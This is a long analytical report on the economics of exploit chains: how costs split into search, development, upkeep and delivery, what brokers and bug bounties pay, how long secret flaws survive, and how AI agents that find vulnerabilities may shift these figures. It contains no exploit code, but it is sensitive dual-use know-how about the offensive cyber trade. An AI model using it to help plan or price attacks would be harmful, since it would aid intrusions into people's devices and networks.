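# How AI agents change the economics of exploit chains

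## What an exploit chain is and where its cost comes from

An exploit chain is a sequence of software attacks in which each attack gets an intruder past another layer of a system's defences. Modern phones, web browsers and company networks have several such layers, and a single flaw seldom opens them all. Anyone who wants full control must find several flaws, turn each into a working attack and make the attacks run in sequence without failing. Few people can do this work and it takes them a long time, which has kept such break-ins rare. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study of secret software flaws, describes the most famous attack that needed several flaws, the Stuxnet worm, which compromised Iran's nuclear programme using four flaws that Microsoft had not yet fixed in its software.

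AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as a command line to carry out long tasks on their own, can now do part of this work. How much they lower the cost of a chain depends on which parts of the work cost the most. Finding flaws faster saves little for an attacker whose main expense is keeping old attacks working.

### Why one flaw is seldom enough

When someone opens a malicious web page, the browser has to run a stranger's code, so it runs that code in a restricted compartment called a sandbox. Chromium's *Multi-process Architecture*, a design document for the open-source project behind Google Chrome, describes a browser made of several processes, or separately running programs. The processes that draw web pages have only restricted access to one another and to the rest of the computer. Chrome can also keep different websites in different processes, as Chromium's *Process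 Model and Site Isolation* explains. Firefox also runs untrusted content in a process with few rights, according to Mozilla's *Security/Sandbox/Process model*, so an attacker who takes over that process still lacks access to the system's full functions and data.

Engineers build these designs expecting the first barrier to fail sometimes. Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers* calls this approach "defense in depth", meaning that further checks limit the damage even after an attacker has bypassed the security logic in the page's process.

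The operating system is the next barrier after the browser. It isolates applications from one another and limits what each user and program can access. In a company, the network usually adds another barrier by separating machines, so controlling one employee's laptop does not give an attacker control of the payroll server. The barriers consist of different software, often from different makers, so a flaw in one usually doesn't help an attacker get past the next.

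Some targets have fewer barriers, and some attackers go around them. Ablon and Bogart point out that deceptive emails typically need no software flaw. Chains matter most against well-defended, up-to-date targets.

### From a flaw to a full compromise

All large programs contain bugs. Ablon and Bogart cite estimates of 3 to 20 bugs per 1,000 lines of code, and far fewer after thorough review. A *vulnerability* is a bug that someone can use to break a security rule, for example to read a file that belongs to another user. A *proof of concept* is code that triggers the vulnerability to show it is real, usually by causing a crash, but gives no control over the program. An *exploit* is a working program that uses the vulnerability to gain something its user should not have.

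Many crashes never lead to a useful exploit. When Ablon and Bogart asked researchers what share of crashes or triggered bugs turn out to be usefully exploitable, the answers included 0.5–1%, 15–20% and 25–30%. One researcher put it as high as 50%, with a search method that weeded out useless bugs early. The number of crashes is therefore a poor guide to the number of exploits that will follow, whether a person or an AI agent produced the crashes.

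An *exploit chain* is a sequence of exploits or exploit steps. A *full compromise* is control of the whole device or network the attacker is targeting. An attacker who controls only the process that draws a web page has an exploit but may still be far from a full compromise.

Vulnerabilities also differ in who knows about them. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the maker does not know of or has not yet patched. An *N-day* is publicly known and has a fix, but remains open on systems whose owners have not installed it. The *patch gap* is the time between a fix becoming visible and a given system installing it. A chain can mix zero-days and N-days. N-days are cheaper because someone else has already found them, but they work only on systems still in the patch gap. Most attacks use flaws that are already known, but Ablon and Bogart observe that attackers need zero-days against organisations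 that patch diligently.

### How success rates multiply

A chain works only if every step works. Its success rate is the product of the rates of its steps:

P(chain) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the chance that a step succeeds once the earlier ones have succeeded. Four steps that each work 80% of the time give 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41. Four fairly good exploits thus make a chain that fails more often than it works.

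In a chain of four steps that each succeed 80% of the time, raising one step to 95% raises the chain's success rate only from 41% to 49%. For the whole chain to work 80% of the time, every step has to reach about 95%. If an attacker could retry each failed step once, with the same 80% odds and no penalty, each step would succeed 96% of the time and the chain 85%. But a failed attempt can crash the program or leave traces for a defender to find, which may rule out a second attempt.

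The same arithmetic applies to how long a chain lasts. Suppose each of four flaws has a 90% chance of staying secret and unfixed for a year, independently of the others. The chance that all four last the year is then 66%. Ablon and Bogart count an exploit as dead once outsiders have found one of its components, even if the others are still secret. Reviving it requires a substitute for that component, which they say may be difficult or trivial to find.

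### The parts of the cost

The cost of a chain has seven parts.

| Part | What the attacker pays for | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Finding usable flaws, including the searches that fail | Once per flaw |
| Exploit development | Turning a flaw into a working exploit | Once per flaw |
| Joining | Making the exploits work in sequence | Once per chain, and again after a part changes |
| Reliability testing | Trials across versions and conditions | Mostly once, with repeats after changes |
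| Upkeep | Checks and repairs as the target software changes | With every update |
| Delivery | Reaching the target and running the operation | With every operation |
| Risk of discovery | Loss of the chain and exposure of the attacker | With every use, and as time passes |

Ablon and Bogart have the most detailed public figures on search and development. They had records from 2002 to 2016 from a private group of exploit developers, which they call BUSBY. Across 159 exploits, the median time from finding a vulnerability to having a fully working exploit was 22 days, with a range from 1 to 955 days. The records did not cover search time, so they asked people in the trade. One company gave an average of about a month, and another gave two to three weeks. Automated testing tools are slow to set up but can then find shallow flaws within seconds. Reading code by hand can take months.

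They used these times to calculate a labour cost. A developer on $150,000 a year costs an employer about $210,000 with overheads. Thirty days of search and 22 of development come to about 37 working days, or $29,915 per exploit. They note that this is a minimum because it excludes equipment, test laboratories and every search that found nothing.

In another of their interviews, a research team said that each member ships about four fully working exploits a year. At a salary of $210,000, each exploit costs $52,500, nearly twice the floor, because a year's pay also covers the dead ends. Four exploits would then cost between $120,000 and $210,000, not counting the work of joining them into a chain. This estimate is rough because it combines one team's output with a typical salary, and the underlying records are a decade old and cover many kinds of software. An exploit for a single layer of a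 current phone may well cost more.

The cost of joining and reliability testing is harder to estimate, since nobody seems to have recorded them separately. Ablon and Bogart say some exploits take so long partly because they need several vulnerabilities combined, and a developer who discovers that a piece is missing has to go back to searching. Making an exploit reliable can take even longer. Two exploits in the BUSBY records took about two years and two and a half years because of reliability problems, and one of them kept working in the laboratory but failing outside it. A real target may be busier than a test machine on a quiet network and have different software loaded. Developers may not have been working for all of that time, since they often shelve a difficult exploit and return to it later.

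An exploit chain needs upkeep once it works. Another RAND study, *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons* (Tierney, Wilson and colleagues), found that makers issue minor updates every 20 days on average for mobile phones and every 178 days for industrial control systems. Many updates leave an exploit intact, but its owner has to check each time. Ellis (2026) estimates in *What Is a Bug Worth?* that, for the best-defended targets, upkeep will have cost more than search and development combined within 12 to 18 months. Ellis's illustrative figure of $200,000 a month would add up to $3.6 million over 18 months. No one has published accounts that would confirm either figure, but it is plausible that upkeep becomes the larger cost for software that changes every three weeks.

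An earlier version of the same framework, *What Is a Bug Worth?* (2026), puts the one-off and recurring parts into a single expression, here without delivery and the risk of discovery:

total cost = cost of finding + cost of developing + (upkeep per month × months in use)

The split matters because cheaper discovery and development saves a larger share of the total for an attacker who needs the chain briefly than for one who wants to keep access for years, unless agents make upkeep cheaper too. In a hypothetical case, finding and developing a chain costs $400,000 together and upkeep costs $20,000 a month. If an AI agent halves the cost of finding and developing the chain, the total for two years falls from $880,000 to $680,000, a saving of 23%. For an attacker who needs the chain for one month, the total falls from $420,000 to $220,000, a saving of 48%.

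Delivery adds to the cost of the exploits themselves. The Atlantic Council (2021), a think tank in Washington, divides offensive cyber capability into five pillars, only one of which covers vulnerability research and exploit development. The other four are producing the malware that the exploit installs, the technical systems for controlling it, managing the operation, and training and support. These can be the larger expense. Tierney and colleagues, drawing on the Marine Corps programme's experience, assume that an implant, the program that maintains access after the exploit has run, takes at least four times the resources of an exploit.

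The risk of discovery also adds to a chain's cost, though not as a direct expense. Another researcher may independently find the same vulnerability (a *collision*) and report it to the maker. The *lifetime* of a vulnerability, from its first private discovery to its public disclosure, averaged 6.9 years in Ablon and Bogart's data, with wide variation. Using a chain adds to the risk because each use gives defenders a chance to notice it. Ellis argues that a chain in a defender's hands is worse than worthless to its former owner because it reveals methods and can point to who was behind the attack. This matters a lot to a state agency that wants to stay hidden, but may matter little to a criminal who expects to disappear within days.

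### Cost, price and value

The cost to produce a chain is what its maker spends on it. The price is what a buyer pays the maker or a broker. The value is what the user gains from it, such as a target's messages or a ransom. People in the field often confuse the three. Ablon and Bogart write that most of the cost of a zero-day exploit comes from its inherent value and short supply, and less from labour, which is true of the price but not of the cost to produce it. They estimated that labour cost at least about $30,000 at a time when most exploits for government buyers sold for $50,000 to $100,000.

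Confusing an exploit's price with its production cost can affect estimates of large sums. Tierney and colleagues estimate that keeping at least five cyber weapons working for five years would cost roughly $125 million to $375 million, and about $625 million in a pessimistic case where weapons are complex and last only from one minor update to the next. They used the published payouts of Zerodium, a company that buys exploits, as the cost of making one. The model shows well how short lifetimes raise spending, because the programme has to procure twice as many weapons in the pessimistic case. But it cannot show what happens when production becomes cheaper, because a seller whose costs have halved can keep charging the old price until competitors appear.

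A chain's value depends on who wants to use it and what other ways in they have. Ellis distinguishes the flaw, the chain and the access the chain provides, and argues that most final customers want only the access. A ransomware gang will pay for a stolen password as readily as for a zero-day if both lead into the same company, so the cheapest way in limits what a chain is worth to it. An intelligence agency that must read one particular phone may have no other way in. *What Is a Bug Worth?* illustrates this with a hypothetical chain that takes over an iPhone without any action by its owner. The chain might bring $500,000 to $2 million from Apple's reward programme and $3 million to $20 million from a government, though it costs the same to build in either case.

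## What buyers pay for exploit chains

Most public evidence on exploit prices comes from brokers, which buy exploits from researchers and resell them, mainly to intelligence agencies and police forces. A few brokers advertise the most they will pay. Software makers also publish the rewards in their *bug bounties*, which pay researchers to report flaws so they can be fixed. Brokers' advertised prices for phone chains rose steeply between 2019 and 2025. They have not visibly fallen since AI agents began helping to build chains, though Google has cut its rewards for simpler finds.

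### Broker prices since 2019

Zerodium was the first broker to publish its prices, according to ForkLog's *The zero-day market*, a 2026 overview of the trade. Zerodium offered the most for *zero-click* chains, which take over a phone without any action by its owner. *One-click* chains, which need the owner to open a link, usually earn less. In September 2019, Zerodium offered more for an Android chain than for an iPhone chain. *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019), a memo from the EU institutions' computer security team, CERT-EU, calls this the first confirmed case of Android exploits being worth more.

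Other brokers then offered much more. In 2023 Operation Zero, a Russian company, raised its offer for phone exploit chains a hundredfold, to $20 million (SecurityWeek, *Russian Zero-Day Acquisition Firm Offers $20 Million for Android, iOS Exploits*). In 2024 Crowdfense, based in the United Arab Emirates, published a new price list with a total budget of $30 million (SecurityWeek, *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*). In August 2025 Advanced Security Solutions, a new broker also based in the Emirates, matched Operation Zero's $20 million offer (Red Hot Cyber, *$20 million in zero-day exploits from broker Advanced Security Solutions*).

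| Date | Broker | What the broker wanted | Highest offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Zerodium | Zero-click Android chain that survives a restart | $2.5 million |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | Zero-click iPhone chain that survives a restart | $2 million |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | Full Android or iPhone chain | $3 million |
| Before the 2023 rise | Operation Zero | Full Android or iPhone chain | $200,000 |
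| 2023 | Operation Zero | Full Android or iPhone chain | $20 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | Zero-click iPhone chain | $5–7 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | Zero-click Android chain | $5 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | One-click Chrome chain on a phone | $2–3 million |
| August 2025 | Advanced Security Solutions | Takeover of any phone by text message | $20 million |
| 2026 | Crowdfense | Zero-click iPhone chain | $7 million |

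Crowdfense's offers are the best guide to the price trend because they all come from one buyer. Its top price for an iPhone chain rose from $3 million to $7 million in five years, or about 18% a year. The 2024 programme also offered up to $9 million for zero-click chains that arrive by text message, so the exact growth rate depends on which products one compares.

The $20 million offers warrant more caution. Operation Zero sells only to customers outside NATO, and researchers in NATO countries take a legal risk by dealing with it, so its price may partly compensate them for that risk. In February 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on the company and its founder. Advanced Security Solutions advertised its $20 million offer the month it was founded, and may have done so partly to attract attention.

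### What a list price measures

A broker's list price is the most it offers for an ideal product. Crowdfense said it would consider only fully functional, top-quality exploits. Its payouts started at $10,000, and it priced partial chains in proportion. Zerodium's payouts depended on how reliable an exploit was, which versions of the software it worked on and which defences it got past (Paganini, 2019, *Android Zero-Day exploits are the most expensive*). Most submissions would therefore earn less than the list price, and many would earn nothing.

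The price also depends on whether the exploit stays secret and keeps working. ForkLog describes the real product as a guaranteed period of covert access. If the seller gives the same flaw to someone else, or the maker fixes it a week after the sale, the buyer has paid millions for very little. Buyers can protect themselves by paying in instalments and stopping when the exploit no longer works.

Buyers also generally cannot inspect an exploit before buying it, according to *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026), which was written from inside the trade. The longer an exploit stays on the market, the more its seller risks losing its value.

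Few sales are public. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) ranks price evidence by reliability and classes brokers' price lists as "offer only", below leaked invoices, government disclosures and well-sourced journalism. Its better-supported entries include $900,000 to the security company Azimuth for work on the San Bernardino attacker's iPhone, and a €960,000 invoice from the spyware maker Hacking Team to Sudan. The first was for a service and the second for a surveillance product, so neither is a good comparison for a broker's offer to a researcher.

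One known sale brought in far less than the advertised prices. Peter Williams, a supplier to Operation Zero, stole eight exploits from a US defence contractor between 2022 and 2025 and sold them for $1.3 million, according to ForkLog. That averages about $162,500 each, less than 1% of Operation Zero's top offer. The comparison is rough because the eight exploits may not have been complete phone chains, and someone selling stolen exploits has little bargaining power.

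List prices can also understate what brokers pay. Sergey Zelenyuk, Operation Zero's chief executive, said in 2023 that Zerodium and Crowdfense were probably paying more than their public lists showed and had not updated them. Zelenyuk had an interest in making his company's $20 million offer look normal, but Crowdfense more than doubled its top iPhone price the next year.

Adverts on criminal forums are even weaker evidence. Antipov (2026), in *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day*, describes a study by the Russian security company BI.ZONE of such adverts from January to October 2026. Microsoft products accounted for 32% of the offers and the website software WordPress for 15%. In a quarter of the adverts, sellers claimed that their exploit worked on current versions. BI.ZONE's researchers gave no independent confirmation of what the exploits could do.

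According to CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026), 77% of the flaws that criminals advertised for sale never received a public description. Buyers may have kept real flaws secret, or many of the flaws may never have existed. The asking price in such an advert is only what an anonymous seller hoped to get. *Confirmed Historical Prices* lists one of $30,000 for an exploit against Fortinet's firewall software.

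### Why edge devices are cheaper

*Edge devices* are the firewalls, routers and remote-access gateways that connect a private network to the internet. An intruder who controls one can use it to get into a whole company, yet exploits for these devices cost a small fraction of the price of a phone chain. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege*, a study of state-sponsored attacks on edge devices, includes price tables from early 2026. Crowdfense offered $100,000 for an exploit that runs an attacker's code on a Cisco, Fortinet or Citrix device, and $50,000 for one that works on home and small-office routers from several makers. Its top iPhone price was 70 times the Cisco price. The gap was similar in 2023, when Operation Zero offered up to $200,000 for exploits for two makers' firewalls and $20 million for a phone, according to Paganini.

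The number of barriers explains part of the difference, since one flaw in an edge device's internet-facing software can be enough to control it. But it can't explain all of it, because Crowdfense offered $500,000 for a comparable exploit against WordPress or Microsoft's web server. The number of ways in probably matters too, since an intruder usually has more ways into a company than into one person's phone.

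TrendAI calls edge-device exploits "significantly underpriced" for the access they provide, and argues that state-sponsored groups favour them because they are cheap enough that the groups can accept losing them. Attackers have used a single edge exploit against hundreds of victims. But the low price is less anomalous than TrendAI suggests, because if many people can find such flaws, competition between sellers will keep prices low however much the access is worth.

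### Why phone chains became more expensive

Better defences made phone chains harder to build. Chaouki Bekrar, Zerodium's founder, said in 2019 that work by Google and Samsung had made full Android chains "very hard and time consuming" to develop. By 2023 a single flaw often wasn't enough to do much on a modern phone, so Operation Zero was advertising for whole chains.

Demand grew as well. Operation Zero attributed its 2023 price increase to "high demand on the market", and Zerodium had raised its price for WhatsApp exploits in 2019 for a similar reason. New brokers with more money entered the trade, according to ForkLog, while faster updates from Apple and Google shortened the useful life of exploits. A shorter life makes each exploit less valuable but forces agencies to buy replacements more often, so it could raise or lower prices.

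Prices fall when supply grows. In 2019, while Android prices were rising, Zerodium cut its offer for one-click iPhone chains. According to CERT-EU, Bekrar said this was because so many iPhone exploits were available that the price of new ones was falling. Cyber Security News reported that Zelenyuk also said the prices on Operation Zero's list depend heavily on availability, and that the $20 million offer might be temporary. If AI agents let many more people build phone chains, the 2019 iPhone market is the closest precedent for the effect on prices.

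### What software makers pay

Bug bounties pay less than exploit brokers because the software's maker fixes the flaw, which ends its use in attacks. Researchers who report flaws to the maker accept less money in return for legal safety and public credit.

Apple announced in October 2025 that it would pay up to $2 million for a chain comparable to those in commercial spyware, with bonuses that could take the total above $5 million. *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (Paganini, 2026) reported that Google's highest reward is $1.5 million, for a zero-click attack that compromises the Titan M security chip in Pixel phones and survives a restart. A full chain against Chrome earns up to $250,000, and also bypassing a memory protection called MiraclePtr can earn a bonus of about the same size.

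Bounty payments are easier to confirm than broker sales. In 2022, Google paid $605,000 for an Android chain of five flaws, its largest bounty at the time. That was about a quarter of $2.5 million, the most Zerodium had advertised for an Android chain.

Contest prizes provide another benchmark. At Pwn2Own, which TrendAI's Zero Day Initiative runs, researchers attack fully updated products for cash. TrendAI calculates that brokers offer about 20 to 40 times as much as Pwn2Own for a phone chain, but only two to five times as much for a home or small-office router. The much larger premium for phones suggests that brokers' customers most value keeping a phone chain secret.

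### How prices can stay high while costs fall

The price of an exploit chain can't stay below the cost of producing it, because no one keeps making chains at a loss. The seller's best alternative offer may set a higher minimum. The most a buyer will pay is what the access is worth to them or what it would cost to get it another way, whichever is lower.

Suppose a chain costs $1 million to build and is worth $6 million to an agency with no other way in. If AI cuts the cost to $300,000 and there is still only one seller, the price can stay near $6 million and the seller keeps the extra $700,000. Several sellers offering equally good chains would undercut one another until the price approached $300,000. The agency could also build its own chain with AI agents, so it wouldn't pay a seller much more than that would cost.

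*Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that researchers and AI agents at the security company XBOW built a Chrome exploit chain in six days in August 2026, with about $40,000 in AI charges. Google paid its full $250,000 reward because it based the payment on what the chain could do, regardless of the AI bill. Crowdfense's list price for a desktop Chrome chain was $1.5 million. The $40,000 leaves out salaries and months of earlier work, so XBOW's profit was smaller than the gap between the AI charges and the reward suggests.

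Exploit chains could fall in price without becoming cheaper to build, because the price also depends on how long the buyer expects a chain to work. An agency that would pay $6 million for a chain it expects to last two years is paying $250,000 a month. If AI-assisted searches by other people cut the expected life to six months, the agency would pay $1.5 million at the same monthly rate.

D'Antoine expects AI to affect the market mainly by shortening the time that exploits stay useful. The "half-day" in the essay's title is a zero-day in software that AI models now search heavily. Buyers should assume that such a flaw will not last long and that others may already have found it. D'Antoine predicts volatile prices, with too many exploits for some products and too few for others. The essay gives no price figures, and its publisher, Margin Research, works in this market, so it is more an insider's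 forecast than a record of what has happened.

### Signs of AI in 2026 prices

There is little evidence that AI has changed what brokers pay for exploit chains. Crowdfense's top offers for iPhone and Android chains were the same in 2026 as in 2024, and no broker is known to have publicly cut a price because of AI. But unchanged price lists are weak evidence of stable prices, since brokers can leave an old list online while negotiating different amounts in private.

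Pixee (2026), a newsletter from a security company, reported that researchers had used an OpenAI model to find a serious WordPress flaw for about $25 of computing. That figure is a cost rather than a price paid by a buyer, and it covers only the computing for one successful search. The newsletter compared it with a broker price of up to $500,000 and concluded that "the price of offense just fell through the floor," but did not report that any broker had lowered its offer.

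Bug bounties show clearer changes. In spring 2026 Google reduced many Chrome rewards and set a base payment of $500 for memory-safety flaws, a common type of programming error, with more for flaws that attackers could reach and exploit. It also dropped bonuses for taking control of the process that draws web pages, typically the first step in a browser chain. Google said AI had made such finds "almost routine", according to Android Authority's *Google will pay you $1.5M if you can hack Pixel's Titan M2* (2026). Paganini attributes the same cut to an overwhelming number of AI-generated reports. Both explanations may be true, but only Google's implies that taking control of that process has become easier.

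Google lowered its rewards for parts of a chain that AI can help find, but kept or raised its rewards for complete attacks. The reward for a complete Chrome chain stayed at $250,000, the maximum that Google (2025) announced in its review of 2024. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reported that Google raised the top Pixel reward from $1 million to $1.5 million, and that its changes to the Android programme favoured types of flaws that AI tools have more trouble finding. Google also expected its total payouts for 2026 to exceed the record $17.1 million of 2025.

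This is the best available sign that AI has affected prices, but Google sets bounties according to what it wants to encourage, so they are not market prices. Google also has less reason to pay for flaws that its own AI tools would find anyway. *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026) reports that the Chrome security team was already receiving more security bugs early in 2026 because AI models had become good at finding them.

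Other programmes have restricted submissions. The Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards people for finding flaws in widely shared software, paused new reports in the spring because it was receiving so many AI-generated ones. Ticong (2026) reports in *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* that Apple limited how many open reports a researcher could have in August, after unchecked AI findings filled its review queue. In October, Google stopped taking reports of product flaws in its open-source programme. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs*, attributes the decision to a sharp rise in automated reports, many of them invalid. The pause lasts until the end of the year, according to BriefTea's *Google paused bug bounty program until year-end due to overwhelming AI reports*.

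These restrictions are weak evidence about the cost of a working chain. Invalid reports take almost no effort to produce but take skilled people time to reject, so they can overwhelm a programme even if AI never produces a usable exploit. The restrictions could still lower broker prices indirectly. A researcher with a genuine chain who faces a closed or slow bounty programme has a weaker alternative to selling to a broker, so the broker can offer less.

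## How long secret vulnerabilities last and how often others find them

Buyers of an exploit chain pay for the time it works, which often ends when someone else finds one of its flaws and reports it to the software's maker. Two American studies from 2017 measured how often different people find the same flaw. RAND studied a private stockpile and found that outsiders published about 6% of its flaws in a typical year. A Harvard study of public bug records found that 13% of serious flaws had a second discoverer, usually within weeks. Both studies predate AI agents. By spring 2026, the people who handle security reports for Linux were receiving duplicate reports every day, so secret flaws in heavily searched software may now last less time than either study suggests.

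### How long flaws stayed secret

Ablon and Bogart had records of 207 exploits from BUSBY, the private group, for products from 64 vendors. They checked what had happened to the underlying flaws by March 2016.

| What had happened by March 2016 | Exploits |
|---|---|
| Outsiders had found a flaw and made it public | 75 |
| The flaws were still secret | 66 |
| The flaws were still secret, in a product its maker no longer updated | 13 |
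| Changes to the code had removed a flaw by chance | 21 |
| BUSBY had published a flaw itself | 8 |
| Uncertain | 24 |

The researchers used survival analysis, a method from medical research for trials that end while some patients are still alive. It counts each exploit that was still secret as having lasted at least until the study ended. A simple average of the ages at which flaws became public would have left out the longest-lived flaws, because they were still secret. The sample for this step was 127 exploits with a known discovery date that were either still secret or known to outsiders.

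A quarter of these exploits relied on a flaw that was publicly discovered within 1.5 years, and half relied on one discovered within 5.1 years. Another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. To calculate a mean, Ablon and Bogart had to extend the survival curve beyond their data, so they assumed that an exploit's risk of discovery stays the same as it ages. This gave a mean of 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8.

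The assumption of constant risk fits the later years better than the early ones. With a constant risk and a mean life of 6.9 years, a quarter of the exploits would have died in 2.0 years, but it took only 1.5. A likely reason is that some flaws were easier to find than others, and outsiders found those first, leaving the harder ones.

The 6.9-year average also measures time to discovery rather than an exploit's working life, and it leaves out the 21 exploits that code changes had disabled in current versions. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that such changes end more of their exploits than rediscovery does, but in BUSBY's records discovery ended 75 exploits and code changes ended 21. In software that its maker still updates, the average working life must be shorter than 6.9 years.

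Ablon and Bogart looked for features that predict how long a flaw stays secret. The type of flaw, the platform and whether the source code was public made no statistically significant difference, but the sample was too small to rule out an effect. BUSBY had bought nine exploits from outside researchers, and the seven that later became public had lasted only 1.4 years on average. Seven is too few to prove much, but it would make sense for a flaw that someone is offering for sale to stay secret for less time.

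### Why the lifetime and the collision rate differ

The collision rate is the share of a stockpile that becomes public over a fixed period, whereas the lifetime describes a single flaw. Ablon and Bogart imagined an owner who adds exploits throughout the year, discards those that have become public by the end, and repeats the process each year. The median share lost per year was 5.76%. With checks every 90 days, the median was 0.87%. When the owner kept everything for all 14 years, 40% had become public by the end. That figure matches the total that includes the eight flaws BUSBY published itself, and without them it would be 36%.

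The mean lifetime and the annual collision rate do not agree when one is converted into the other. At constant risk, a mean lifetime of 6.9 years implies that a flaw has a 13.5% chance of becoming public each year, more than twice the collision rate of 5.76%. A steady loss of 5.76% a year would imply a mean lifetime of almost 17 years.

This gap has several causes. The median gives little weight to bad years, and the yearly rates varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points. An exploit that joins the stockpile in November is at risk for only a few weeks before the yearly count. The yearly calculation also included exploits of uncertain status and those that code changes had removed, both of which the lifetime calculation left out. The 90-day figure is even less reliable as a measure of risk, because several of the 90-day periods had no losses and pulled the median towards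 zero. With 30-day periods the median was zero, although flaws were still becoming public.

The collision rate therefore helps someone estimate how much of a varied stockpile they should expect to lose in an ordinary year. The 13.5% figure is a better guide for the owner of one particular flaw.

### Rediscovery in public bug records

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used a different kind of data, records of flaws reported to software makers. They counted how many flaws at least two different parties had reported. They included only flaws of high or critical severity, except in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, for which they also included medium-severity flaws.

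| Software | Period | Flaws | Flaws with a second discoverer | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Second reports came soon after the first. In Chrome, 6.9% of flaws were reported again within a month and 9.5% within three months. Only 10 of the 195 second reports came after more than six months. In Android, 13.9% of flaws were reported again within a month and 20.2% within three.

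These rates depend heavily on how one counts. In the first version of the paper, from July 2017, Herr and colleagues relied on the "duplicate" label in Chrome's bug database. They then discovered that some of those duplicates were repeat reports from Google's automatic testing system or from a single person. In the October revision they counted a duplicate only when two different parties had reported the same bug, and the Firefox rate fell from 17.1% to 14.0%. In slides for a joint panel, Herr, Ablon and colleagues listed 6.2% for Chrome, little more than half the final figure, from nearly the same number of flaws.

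Other errors push the rates down. Once a fix is public, a second discoverer has little reason to report the flaw, so later rediscoveries mostly go uncounted. When an outsider reports a flaw that the maker's own staff had already found, the maker often doesn't record the earlier discovery. The OpenSSL rate is almost certainly too low because of similar gaps in its records. Two groups discovered its most famous flaw, Heartbleed, within days of each other in 2014, but the project's records list only one of them.

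Duplicate reports can also overstate how often people rediscover flaws, because a few bounty hunters submit the same flaw under several names. Researchers also tend to look where others have had success, so two discoveries may not be fully independent. The duplicate rate also varies with severity. The bounty company Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most severe flaws had duplicates, compared with 28.1% in the next category down.

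### Why the two studies disagree

The gap is widest over short periods. RAND's 90-day collision rate was 0.87%. Chrome's three-month rate was 11 times as high, and Android's was 23 times as high.

Most of the difference comes from which flaws entered each dataset. The Harvard data included only flaws that somebody had found and reported, in popular software where many people look for flaws to earn money or reputation. A flaw easy enough for one of these people to find is often easy enough for another. BUSBY's records included flaws that no outsider ever found, and many of the recorded flaws were in software that fewer people searched than Chrome.

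The two datasets also measure from different starting points. In the Harvard data, the period runs from the first report of a flaw to the release of a fix. New features and new testing tools tend to attract several searchers at once, so a second report often comes soon after the first. In the BUSBY data, the period starts when BUSBY's own researchers found a flaw, which might have been years before anyone else took an interest in that code.

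Herr and colleagues accepted that the two studies asked somewhat different questions, but they rejected RAND's conclusion that the rediscovery rate is as low as 6% a year and below 1% in the first 90 days. They pointed out that RAND had usable dates for only about 127 flaws, roughly nine for each year, and had not released its data for others to check. They published their own records. They also conceded that they could not say how their rates apply to flaws that intelligence agencies hold, because so little is known about those. In their July abstract, they had combined their rates with an estimate of the US National Security Agency's holdings and suggested that rediscovery of government secrets might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. They removed that calculation from the October revision.

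Ablon and Bogart wrote that their results apply only to similar collections. They thought their rediscovery rate might be low because people who search for private use look for different flaws than bounty hunters do and use different methods. Automated testing, for example, tends to find different flaws than reading code does. They also noted that they had compared a private stockpile with public knowledge, whereas a government would most like to know how much its stockpile overlaps with a rival's. That overlap could be larger, because the two sides want similar things, or smaller, because each tends to stop searching a target once it has a few flaws.

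In *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, a commentary on RAND's study, Clary (2017) argued that American agencies and their rivals may be searching quite different software, which would also reduce the overlap. Clary also pointed out that RAND's rate leaves out theft, which had recently exposed hacking tools from the NSA and the CIA.

Neither study counts rediscoveries that are kept secret, so a flaw with several secret owners can appear in both datasets as undiscovered. A chain against Chrome or Android targets software like that in the Harvard sample, but its flaws resemble BUSBY's because a skilled team selected them for their usefulness. Before AI agents, the true rediscovery rate for such flaws probably lay between the two studies' estimates.

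### How soon a chain loses its first flaw

The flaws' chances of staying secret multiply along a chain, just as success rates do. Suppose each flaw runs a constant risk of discovery and has a mean lifetime of L years. The chance that one flaw is still secret after t years is e^(−t/L). If a chain has k flaws and outsiders discover them independently, the chance that all are still secret is e^(−kt/L). This is the same kind of curve with a shorter mean:

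mean time to first loss = L / k

With RAND's mean of 6.9 years per flaw, a chain of two flaws lasts an average of 3.5 years before it loses one, and a chain of four lasts 1.7 years. RAND's confidence interval for the mean puts the four-flaw average between 1.3 and 2.2 years. A few long-lived chains pull that average up, so half of all four-flaw chains would have lost a flaw within 1.2 years.

The formula assumes a constant risk, which probably makes it too optimistic for newly found flaws. Three quarters of BUSBY's exploits survived their first 1.5 years. If each of four flaws has that chance, all four survive that long 32% of the time, while the formula gives 42%. Using RAND's yearly collision rate as the risk for each flaw would be even more optimistic, giving four flaws a 79% chance of lasting a year, compared with 56% from the formula. The choice between RAND's two measures affects the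 estimate more than the confidence interval does.

It is also doubtful that the flaws in a chain are lost independently. Ablon and Bogart describe how many researchers turn to a piece of code once someone has published a flaw in it. If two flaws in a chain are close together in the code, the loss of one can soon lead to the loss of the other. When losses cluster, the first comes later on average than the formula predicts, but the owner may then have to replace several parts of the chain.

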